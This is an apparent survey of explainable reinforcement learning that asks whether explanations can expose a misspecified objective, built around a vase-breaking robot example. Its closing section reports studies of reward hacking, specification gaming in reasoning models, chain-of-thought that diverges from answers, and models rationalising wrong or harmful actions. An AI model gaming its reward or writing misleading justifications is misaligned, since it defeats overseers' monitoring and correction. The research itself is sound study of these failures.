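The method of van der Waa and colleagues starts from the user's question. The agent has a learned policy, which takes the short route, but no policy for the foil, so the method has to construct one. It adds a bonus to the actions the user asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ contains the values the agent learned, $Q_I$ is the bonus, and the agent picks actions from the combined values $Q_f$ in its usual way. The bonus has to be just large enough to change the choice. The long route is 1.5 behind, so with a margin of 10% the bonus is 1.65. That brings the long route to 5.65, and the foil policy takes it. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the two rewards in an order that would make the foil less attractive, but the stated aim is clear.)

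The bonus fades with distance from the place where the user asked the question, so far enough away the foil policy matches the agent's own. The agent may also depart from the user's suggestion wherever another action yields more reward in the long run. The paper presents this as an advantage because the simulation then shows how the agent would really behave. But the stated reward determines where the agent departs. If the robot could switch routes halfway, a foil policy that set out on the long route might cut back across the carpet, and both routes in the comparison would then break the vase.

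Next, the method simulates both policies, following the most probable result of each action. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into outcomes with names that a person can understand. The method then removes the outcomes that the two routes share. Suppose the possible outcomes are "reaches the goal", "arrives within five steps" and "crosses the carpet". The short route has all three and the long route only the first, which leaves

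$$\{\text{goal},\ \text{within five steps},\ \text{carpet}\}\setminus\{\text{goal}\}=\{\text{within five steps},\ \text{carpet}\}$$

The user learns that the short route gets the robot there within five steps but crosses the carpet. If "arrives within five steps" were not on the list of outcomes, the explanation would mention only the carpet, which is a reason against the robot's choice. Comparing sets of outcomes ignores how many steps each route takes unless someone has defined an outcome for it.

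### Splitting the value into parts

Reward decomposition keeps the numbers. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the parts of one Q-value from the parts of the other and call the result a reward difference explanation. With the parts in the order goal, steps, carpet, the robot's is

$$\Delta(\text{short},\text{long})=(10,-4,-0.5)-(10,-6,0)=(0,+2,-0.5)$$

The user sees this as a bar chart, with a tall bar for steps and a small bar in the opposite direction for the carpet.

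The agent can't reliably learn the parts by learning the best possible value of each one separately, because those values may come from different routes. For the robot just outside the door, the best value for steps is −4, on the short route, and the best value for the carpet is 0, on the long route. With the 10 for the goal, these add up to 6, the value of a quick route that avoids the carpet, but no such route exists. In a small grid world with cliffs, gold and a treasure chest, an agent that learned this way stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the agent estimated that by waiting it could get both the treasure and the gold.

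To avoid this, the method first finds the next action with the best total, and then updates every part on the assumption that the agent takes that action:

$$a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a'),\qquad Q_c(s,a)\ \text{moves towards}\ r_c+\gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$$

All the parts then describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part converges to its true value under the best policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning.

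A reward can have many parts, and a chart with a dozen bars is hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If $d$ is the total size of the disadvantages, it is

$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

For the vase robot, $d$ is 0.5, from the carpet, and the 2 for steps outweighs it, so the explanation shrinks to one word, "steps". The full definition adds a companion set to show why the user needs every advantage on the list. This is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the listed advantages once the smallest of them is removed. Here, removing "steps" leaves no advantages, so the companion set contains only the carpet.

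*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, gives an example where the saving is larger. Their agent collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning, and the programmer has labelled nine types of reward, one for each piece of fruit and one for the lightning. In one position, moving right has four disadvantages compared with moving up. They total 0.20, and it takes three pieces of fruit, together worth 0.22, to outweigh them. When moving right is compared with moving left, a single piece worth 0.14 outweighs disadvantages of 0.12. In the great majority of comparisons, one type of reward was enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

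These charts can expose a bad reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, using a reward that included shaping bonuses, such as one for being closer to the landing pad. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the bonuses for speed and distance almost entirely determined the agent's choices. The researchers recognised the problem because they already knew that the bonuses were only a means to a safe landing. A tall bar for a shaping bonus is also a warning, because a harmless bonus cancels when the agent compares two actions and so should have no bar. The tall bar means that the bonus is changing what the agent does, or that the agent's estimates are wrong.

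### A missing concern has no bar

The landing reward gave some concerns too much weight, whereas the vase robot's reward leaves one out. A chart can't show this omission because it has one bar for each part of the reward, and the vase is not a part. The bars add up to 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, exactly the gap between the two routes' totals, because those totals leave out the vase too. A reader therefore sees no discrepancy that might suggest something is missing.

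Shortening the explanation can hide even a concern that the reward includes. Suppose the designer remembered the vase but typed 0.2 instead of 20. The full chart then shows +2 for steps, −0.5 for the carpet and −0.2 for the vase, and a designer who saw such a small bar next to the word "vase" would probably notice the mistake. But the vase appears in neither the minimal explanation, which is still "steps", nor its companion, which is still the carpet because the definition prefers the larger disadvantage when either would be enough.

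Newer tools make decomposition more convenient but have the same limit. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split the reward code into components, so nobody has to label them by hand, but the model can only split what the code contains. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component by a number, normally 1, which a user can set to 0 to stop the agent from acting on that component. The vase robot's reward has no component for the vase, so the user has no number to change for it. Setting the carpet's number to 0 leaves the robot on the short route, which now scores 2 more than the long one. Setting the number for steps to 0 instead sends it the long way, which then scores 0.5 more, and the vase survives only because the robot is avoiding the carpet.

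Counterfactual explanations miss the vase for a different reason. These methods look for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, if the short route were two steps longer, its value would be 3.5 and the robot would take the long route. Removing the vase or adding three more would not affect the robot's choice, so a search for changes that alter the choice would not return either change. A user who thought to try them could learn a lot from seeing that the choice stays the same. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

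### Predicting things the reward ignores

An agent can also learn to predict events that its reward doesn't mention. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have a person choose features of the future that mean something to people, such as fuel use or time spent in a danger zone. The agent learns to predict how much of each feature will follow an action, and a second network combines the predictions into a Q-value. The explanation multiplies each difference in the predictions by the weight that the second network gives it. Suppose somebody includes broken vases among the robot's features, and the network learns exactly the weights in the reward:

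| Feature | Short route | Long route | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Steps | 4 | 6 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Carpet crossings | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Vases broken | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot correctly predicts that the vase will break, but this prediction contributes nothing to its choice. A user who looks only at the contributions sees the same chart as before.

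Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in Q-values. They criticise van der Waa's method because its simulated outcomes have no such connection to the agent's preference. As a criticism of how well that method describes the robot's reasons, this is fair. But the vase is a consequence that played no part in the robot's reasons, and a sound explanation has to give it a contribution of zero. For someone looking for a fault in the reward, the raw predictions are more useful than the sound explanation. Lin and colleagues' own displays include both. (A real network might not learn a weight of exactly zero. If vases always stood on short routes in training, it could come to treat a broken vase as a good sign, and a bar in favour of breaking vases would get anyone's attention.)

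The flaws that Lin and colleagues' method exposed in agents were failures to pursue the reward well. One agent, balancing a pole on a moving cart, pushed the cart towards the left end of its track when the cart was already dangerously close to that end. The explanation showed that the agent gave too much weight to the pole's angle, probably because it had seldom been near that end in training.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record where the agent expects to go. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a map, $H$, of how often it expects to visit each state and take each action there. Multiplying the map by the rewards gives back the Q-value:

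$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}H_{s,a}(s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

Developers have to build the map during training. Yau and colleagues prove that nobody can in general reconstruct it from the Q-values afterwards, because different futures can have the same value. In their example, an agent can go up or down at the start and finish with a reward of 2 either way, so you can't tell from the value 2 which way it expects to go.

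The map also lets someone score the robot's expected future with a different reward, without retraining. If the robot's states record whether the vase is intact, a reward that includes the designer's penalty of 20 gives the short route a score of −14.5. But a person must have thought of the vase to supply this second reward.

More recent work adds probabilities and timing. In a version of the room where the vase falls one time in ten, the most probable simulation leaves it standing. The simulated explanation then omits the breakage even if "breaks a vase" is on the list of outcomes. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make this objection to van der Waa's method in general terms, and also object that it needs a model of the environment. Their agent learns from experience the probability that a given event happens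 exactly $h$ steps after an action:

$$E_h^\pi(s,a)=P\big[(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\in\mathcal{E}\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the user-defined set of transitions that count as the event. For the robot, the explanation could be that the short route has a 10% chance of breaking the vase on its second step, while the long route has no chance of breaking it.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel or get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi went straight to its passenger, and with 9 it refueled first. The predictions for 10 units showed that the taxi could break down around the tenth step if there was enough traffic. They suggest that a designer could use such predictions to adjust the penalty for running out, so that the taxi also refuels when it starts with 10 units. In another state, the taxi's preferred action led to about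 a 50% chance of running out of fuel six steps later. The method gives this probability, but the designer has to decide whether the taxi should take that kind of risk.

### Choosing the outcomes and the foil

If van der Waa's list of outcomes includes "breaks a vase", and the vase is sure to fall, the explanation discloses the damage. It describes the short route as one that gets the robot to its destination within five steps, crosses the carpet and breaks a vase. The explanation can include the vase because the list is separate from the reward. In the paper's example, the traps and the monster share a single penalty in the reward, but the explanation treats them as different outcomes.

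So it matters a great deal who writes the list. The paper suggests, as an example, listing "the outcomes that the developer had in mind when designing the reward function". But a developer who forgot the vase when designing the reward function will also leave it off the list. The resident of the house would be a better choice, and the job is fairly easy, since naming an outcome doesn't require deciding whether the penalty for a broken vase should be 20 or 12. The classifiers must also be able to recognise a broken vase, and the simulation must be able to predict one, which it can't do if it was trained only on rooms without vases.

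*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea of explaining something other than the reward. It lets the user define a behaviour as any function that turns a policy into a number, $m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$, where a higher number means more of the behaviour. Training still uses only the reward, and the user asks why $m$ is high. One example in the paper is a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. No single choice of the song is wrong, so an explanation of one choice would miss the problem.

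For the vase robot, $m$ could be the average probability, over a fixed collection of rooms, that it picks a route passing close to something fragile. Computing this needs no simulation, because it depends on the robot's choices and not on what happens afterwards, but the user has to know already that such routes are dangerous. Rachum and colleagues propose ways that three existing methods could answer such questions and provide a driving simulator for trying them, but they haven't yet built an explanation method themselves. They also found that little earlier research looks at the objective. Of the papers they surveyed, 105 explain single actions, 192 explain policies, and 3 explain what the agent is optimising.

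In Van der Waa's method, the user chooses the foil and so can only ask about alternatives that come to mind. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* has the agent choose it instead. For each concern in its cost function, the agent looks for an alternative that does better on that concern, considering only plans that can't be improved on one concern without doing worse on another. It then reports what the alternative would gain and lose. The vase robot would offer the long route, which saves the carpet but takes two more steps.

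Suppose a middle route also crosses the carpet but goes round the vase, taking 5 steps. Its value under the stated reward is 4.5. It is slower than the short route and no better for the carpet, so the agent would never offer it as an alternative. Once the designer adds the penalty for the vase, the middle route is the best of the three. A resident who can see the room could point it out immediately.

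*TalkToAgent* lets the user ask not only about a single different action but also about larger foils, such as a different style of behaviour or a different control strategy like simple on/off switching. It can compare these alternatives using the parts of the reward. The user can therefore ask a much wider range of questions, but the answers are still in the reward's own categories.

Each of these foils is something the same robot might have done. Someone could instead ask why this robot broke its vase when the neighbour's robot spared one. The answer might be that the neighbour's designer penalized breaking vases. The methods described so far cannot give that answer, because they use the same reward on both sides of the comparison.

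### Correcting the user's beliefs

In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) call an explanation given only in the agent's own terms a "soliloquy". They think it may be good enough for an expert debugging the system, but not for most users, who often have a different picture of the task. They study planning, in which an agent works out a sequence of actions from an explicit model of its goal and of what each action requires, does and costs. The user also has a model of the agent, and the agent keeps an estimate of that model.

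A plan puzzles the user when their model implies that a better one exists. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model. In the paper's example, a robot tucks in its arm before it moves, which the user sees as a wasted action. The explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm, and once the user's model includes this fact, it no longer implies a better plan.

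The method finds the shortest explanation by trying small sets of corrections before larger ones. A correction can add something only the robot's model contains or delete something only the user's model contains. It can concern goals and costs as well as facts about the world.

Suppose the resident assumes that the robot loses 20 for breaking a vase. The short route would then be worth −14.5, and the robot's choice would make no sense to the resident. The method finds that this penalty is in the resident's model but not in the robot's, and deletes it from the resident's. The resulting explanation is that the robot loses nothing for breaking a vase. Reward decomposition could not show this, but this method can because the resident's beliefs include the vase.

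Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the need for an explanation to the user's misunderstanding of the robot, and their method stops once the plan looks optimal. The correction is true as information about the robot, and a resident who takes it that way can still care about the vase and complain to the designer. But a resident who takes it as information about the task may conclude that breaking the vase was acceptable. The only person in a position to spot the fault would then no longer see it as one. The basic method corrects only the user, though Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model may be wrong and that the robot might have to revise it in a fuller dialogue.

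The preference for short explanations can also keep the flaw in the objective hidden. Suppose furniture is blocking the long route and the resident doesn't know. Telling them about the furniture is enough to show that the short route is the best one available, so the explanation need not mention that the robot's objective has no penalty for breaking the vase. The resident goes on believing that the robot would have spared the vase if it could. Sreedharan and colleagues also define a stricter explanation, which must remain valid whatever else the user later learns about the robot, but the explanation about the furniture meets this requirement too. Only a complete list of the differences between the two models is sure to include the missing penalty, and such a list can be very long.

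Later work uses the same pair of models to look for faults in the instructions. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines misspecification in terms of the user's expectations. It points out that a user who is wrong about the environment may be unable to write a suitable reward, because any reward that produced the right behaviour would look wrong to them.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study goals that people leave unstated because they expect them to be met anyway. A tourist who asks for a route to a museum may want to see certain landmarks on the way, but not mention them because every route the tourist knows goes past them. An agent that knows about the metro could skip them all. Their agent looks for places that are unavoidable in the user's model, and if it can't include them all in its plan, it asks which ones the user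 wants. The basic form of model reconciliation would tell the tourist about the metro, whereas this agent allows that its instructions may have been incomplete.

### Including the designer's goals

In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) object that explanations of a robot's behaviour usually leave out the person who designed the robot and its surroundings. They focus mainly on goals that designers hide from users. In their example, a designer wants a robot's operator to see advertisements. The designer makes the robot too wide for a narrow passage, puts boxes in the way and starts the robot facing a direction that suits this goal. The robot then recommends a route past the advertisements. The explanation is that this is one of the shortest routes the robot can fit through, which is true.

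Their proposal extends model reconciliation. The first part of the explanation corrects the user's model until the robot's plan makes sense, as before. The second part shows that, in this set-up, every optimal plan also achieves the designer's goal. Where possible, it also names something the designer could have set up differently, such as the position of the boxes, to allow an optimal plan that avoids the advertisements. On standard planning problems, ordinary explanations took less than half a second on average, while the combined ones took between about 8 and 76 seconds because of the extra search.

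In a trial with 120 people, participants were less likely to resist the designer's goal when they knew it. When choosing between a route with advertisements and one without, they chose the one without 55.8% of the time after an explanation of the robot alone, and 18.3% of the time after one that included the designer. Some participants seem to have taken the designer's goal as part of their instructions.

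The method tests a guess about the designer's goal and does not discover the goal itself. Caglar and colleagues expect that designers will often want to conceal their goal, so they have in mind an independent tool that takes the guess as one of its inputs. Such a tool could also help with a goal that the designer forgot to put in the reward. Suppose the resident guesses "keep the vase intact." The tool has to show that every optimal plan keeps the vase intact, which it can't do because the robot's optimal plan breaks it. The resident would then know that the robot's design does not protect the vase, but would still have to ask the designer whether that was deliberate.

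## User studies of explanations

If an agent's objective leaves out a vase, a chart that explains the agent's choices in terms of that objective will omit the vase too, but someone reading the chart might still notice that something is wrong. Experimenters have rarely tested whether readers do. They usually ask participants to predict the agent's next action or identify its goal, and a participant can do both perfectly without knowing whether the agent should have that goal.

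### Predicting and describing an agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game and recruited 124 people with no background in AI. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. Participants guessed which object it would attack, then saw its choice. One group saw no explanations. The others saw reward decomposition bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's value estimates), or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

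People who saw the bars wrote better descriptions than people who didn't. No group's predictions improved over the session. At one point the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and 77% of participants guessed wrong, slightly worse than chance. At three other points, people who saw both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those who saw neither predicted best, apparently because some participants tried to use everything they had seen.

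Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, found a real fault in the agent. The bars showed heavy predicted penalties for harming friendly units, even when the agent was attacking an enemy, yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had an alternative. It had learned its values while exploring, when it sometimes hit friends at random, and those values still reflected the accidents after exploration stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia. A participant could spot it by comparing the agent's predictions with its behaviour, without knowing what the designer wanted. The agent was supposed to maximise its score, and the score was its reward, so the fault was in its estimates and not in its objective.

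### Naming what an agent is after

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on different rewards and asked people which of two things each agent prioritized. After screening, 127 participants judged agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. Some saw reward bars for selected moments, and others saw short videos of the agent instead. The bars improved accuracy in both games, but the questions were still hard. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Even the most successful group, which saw bars for the most consequential moments, judged this agent correctly only 55% of the time. The two video groups were correct 18% and 26% of the time.

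The comparison somewhat favours the bars, because they display Q-values and the researchers used both Q-values and play to establish the Pacman agents' true priorities. Septon and colleagues accept that the method may have suited the task too well.

No one asked participants whether the agents' priorities were acceptable. The agent that earned 8 points for speeding up lost only 3, plus any later rewards, for a crash, and most passengers would probably object to that. But the explanation had no separate bar for crashing, because the agent kept separate values only for the three things that earned it points. The Pacman participants had read the game's official scoring beforehand, so they could have judged whether an agent that strongly favored power pills was playing well, but the questionnaire did not include that question.

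Participants in *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) also studied three Pacman agents with different rewards. They saw five moments from each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Some also saw counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a moment in which the agent should choose a different action. On a scale with a maximum of 3 points, the 30 people without these images averaged 0.8, the 28 who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65.

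Huber and colleagues compare their result with those of two earlier studies, giving 37% of the maximum score for saliency maps, 50% for their own counterfactual images and 60% for the reward decomposition that Septon and colleagues tested. These figures are not a reliable ranking because they come from different groups of people doing different versions of the task. The counterfactual score, 1.65 out of 3, is also 55%, not 50%. The saliency study found that people did no better with the maps than with the same moments shown without them, so the 37% doesn't measure a benefit from the maps.

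*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, which includes a goal no player would want. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They told 100 participants the four goals, but not which agent had which. Each participant saw an explanation of an agent's decision and chose one of the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

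| What the participant saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants who saw the expected rewards correctly named "lose a life" 50.5% of the time, much more often than they named the other goals. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the minus sign. Everybody who knows the game knows that the player is meant to stay alive, so participants who named this goal had more or less found the fault, but like the vase's owner, they already knew what the reward should have been.

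When participants saw only a sentence about the agent's next action, 255 of their 400 answers were "survive" or "eat dots", although half the agents had other goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to do something sensible. If so, this seriously hinders finding wrong objectives, because readers assume the intended goal and interpret whatever the agent does as pursuing it. Confidence did not indicate accuracy, since participants who felt very confident after reading such a sentence were right 20.8% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, so chance is the only baseline.

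### Choosing an agent for a stated purpose

Huber and colleagues also gave participants a goal, either scoring points or surviving for a long time, and asked which of two agents should play on their behalf. This task is closer to judging an objective, because participants must decide which agent serves the goal they were given. Participants who had seen counterfactual images chose no better than those who hadn't, even though they understood the agents' strategies better.

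Huber and colleagues think the participants didn't know the game well enough. An aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, because eating blue ghosts earns many points, but people often assume that the player who survives longer will score more.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, found much the same with a different method. Their counterfactuals show only situations that the agent could reach from its current one. In a grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon, 63 people who saw these explanations predicted its actions correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for 58 people who saw explanations from Huber and colleagues' method. Participants then chose which of two agents they would use to keep costs low, and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, while guessing would give 50%. Both groups saw explanations, so the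 study can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### Looking for something wrong

Some studies ask participants to find a fault, but they usually tell them what the agent should have done. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to make coffee. The recipes were fictional and could include lava, so participants could not rely on knowing how coffee is made. The experimenters had trained the robot in a fixed kitchen and then moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants knew the task and that the kitchen had been changed, and all saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of how the kitchen would have had to look for the robot to choose the right action.

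The 37 participants who saw the images identified the cause of the robot's failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the other 33. This is a large effect, and it is useful for people whose robot has misunderstood its surroundings. But the robot's objective was correct. The images show what the robot expected of the world, and the participants already knew that it was supposed to make coffee. Those who saw the images also reported more trust in the robot, although it failed in all four scenarios.

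Other studies provide the standard in different ways. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) told participants that one of two agents might have faulty sensors and asked which one. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), 13 people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for faults in driving agents, including one that tried to collide with other cars, which they knew was wrong without being told. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) had participants report abnormal behaviour and used peer review to decide which reports were correct. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study with a real robot arm, participants knew all four task objectives from the start.

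Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, come closest to asking whether an agent has the wrong objective. Their agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The 280 participants knew the scoring: 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. They corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed a new policy that agreed with their corrections, chosen from a set the researchers had trained in advance on different weights for balls and lava. A bad update could therefore give the participant an agent that was good at pursuing the wrong reward.

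Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. When the update had made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched them on a board that highlighted the difference between the policies. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

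So people can recognise a harmful change in an agent if they know what they want and see the right demonstration. In this experiment, the scoring was the intended objective. Participants could see it, and the researchers used it to find the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. A designer who has forgotten the vase could not choose a demonstration this way. They could still look for rooms where two policies behave very differently, which doesn't require knowing which behaviour is better, and then ask the resident to watch.

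### Language models that explain another agent

Developers increasingly use language models to explain an agent's decisions to its operators in plain English. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audits such explanations for an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimates, the latest observation, a forecast and the chosen action, and explained the action in one sentence.

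The researchers picked 20 cases per model in which the agent had acted wrongly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%). The models quoted the figures correctly but described the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast.

With 20 cases per model, the data are compatible with a true rate for GPT-4o of about 58% to 92%, and they don't show that any model is worse than another. Raval and colleagues did not record how they selected the cases, which all came from about eight days of data. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models might do better. Raval and colleagues also asked the models why the agent chose the action, which presupposes that it had a good reason, and told them to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics. The models may therefore have simply followed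 instructions. Raval and colleagues reply that real deployments use prompts like this, but they did not try asking whether the action was justified.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that an action was wrong, and that the model justifies every right action and 80% of wrong ones. After reading a justification, the operator should still think there is a 17% chance that the action was wrong, or 19% if the model justifies 95% of wrong actions. A justification should therefore reassure the operator very little. The audit had no human readers, so it can't show how much justifications would reassure people in practice.

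The audit did not involve a misspecified objective. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner gave a higher score to an action in the opposite direction. The language model did not receive those scores. Comparing them, which is a form of explanation within the objective, would have exposed the mistakes that the fluent sentences hid.

### A direct test

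A test of the thesis would need agents with right and wrong objectives, and participants who don't know in advance which is which. Solomon and colleagues' coloured balls would suit it, with one agent trained on the intended scoring and another on a version that swaps the values of blue and red. A vase would be a poor choice because participants already know that people don't want their vases broken, and they could use that knowledge, rather than the explanations, to spot the wrong objective.

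Every participant would read the agent's reward, and half would also learn what the designer wanted. Within each half, participants would see no explanation, reward bars or demonstrations. All of them would then judge whether the agent has the objective its designer intended. If the thesis is right, participants who don't know what the designer wanted should be correct about half the time whatever they are shown, because they can't tell whether a tall bar for red balls is a mistake. If the bars let them reliably identify agents with the wrong objective, the thesis is false. Participants who do know what the designer wanted might benefit from an explanation, but only if the reward is too complicated to judge by reading it.

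Nobody appears to have run this experiment on agents. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) list ways to measure whether an explanation works, including whether participants can predict the agent's next action, name its goal and complete a task with it. They also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, which several of these studies lack. None of their measures tests whether the agent's goal is the one somebody intended.

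The closest existing study design, from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), uses image classifiers. Some of them relied on a spurious signal, a feature that happened to go with the right answer in the training images. Participants saw explanations and rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier. No explanation method led participants who didn't know about the signal to clearly reject the faulty classifiers, and only one, TCAV, did so for participants who knew. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the classifier, so people can use it to check for a fault they already suspect.

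*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well explanation methods detect spurious signals that nobody knows about in advance. It argues, however, that some methods may succeed. Even if they do, this would not show that explanations can expose a misspecified objective, because a model that relies on a spurious signal is more like the robot that learned to head for windows than the robot whose reward omits the vase.

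## Training experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning

A language model's written reasoning might mention the vase even if the model's reward has no term for it. Researchers study how training affects such reasoning by training models on rewards they know are wrong and reading what the models write.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but changes in training may undo this advantage. The training that produces long chains of thought also seems to encourage reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action could score highly. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models take such actions substantially more often, and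 a larger reasoning budget raised the rate slightly further.

### How a reward shapes reasoning

The vase robot's "5.5 against 4" reports numbers that the robot compared. A chain of thought is text from the same model that writes the answer, and training changes the two together. In one common method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, each consisting of some reasoning and an answer. A grader scores only the answers. The training step then compares each response's score with the average of its group of $G$ responses:

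$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

The step makes all the text of response $i$, including the reasoning, more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if $A_i$ is negative.

Suppose a prompt asks for at most 909 words, but the grader mistakenly rewards only longer answers. The model writes eight responses, and only one exceeds the limit. That response scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.125. The long response gets an $A_i$ of 0.875, and each of the others gets −0.125.

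If all eight chains of thought open with the same promise to stay under 909 words, the total push on that sentence is

$$0.875-7\times 0.125=0$$

The training step doesn't push the model to change it. But if only the long response contains a list of thirty topics to cover, that list gets the full push of 0.875. After many such steps, the model may still begin by promising to obey the limit, then plan an answer that can't fit.

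The reasoning may also have little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a chain of thought short at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its final answer after a few words of reasoning as after all of it, the rest made no difference to that answer. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The reasoning's effect on the answer shrank during training on 19 of them, and on 18 it had almost no effect by the end.

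Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where the reasoning had little influence and another model couldn't work out the answer from it, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned. On the other puzzles, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be a faithful explanation if the model needs it to get the answer, but the reader can't assume that the model needs it.

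Even when a model's reasoning affects its answer, it may not help a reader detect a wrong objective. The model can openly justify its action by the wrong goal. A reader who knows the intended objective may then spot the fault, as the vase's owner did, but anyone else sees a plausible argument for the wrong action. The model can also recite the intended goal while its answer serves the specified reward. Then even a reader who knows what the designer wanted may see nothing wrong.

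### Arguing for the trained goal

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on user feedback changed the justifications models wrote as well as their answers. It called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of building elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. It also cautioned that the written reasoning might not show how the models reached their decisions.

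To produce the effect deliberately, Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, in five settings. In one, the reward favoured compliance with harmful requests. In the other four, it favoured safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. They then prompted each model with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned.

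As training went on, the models followed these principles less and reinterpreted them more. One model, whose constitution favoured long-term benefit, recommended an immediate payoff, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Another reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

One model was trained to prefer safe options and another to prefer risky ones. Each gave reasons for its trained preference when its constitution prescribed the opposite. Since training produces arguments for whichever preference it rewards, the existence of an argument is no evidence that the reward was right.

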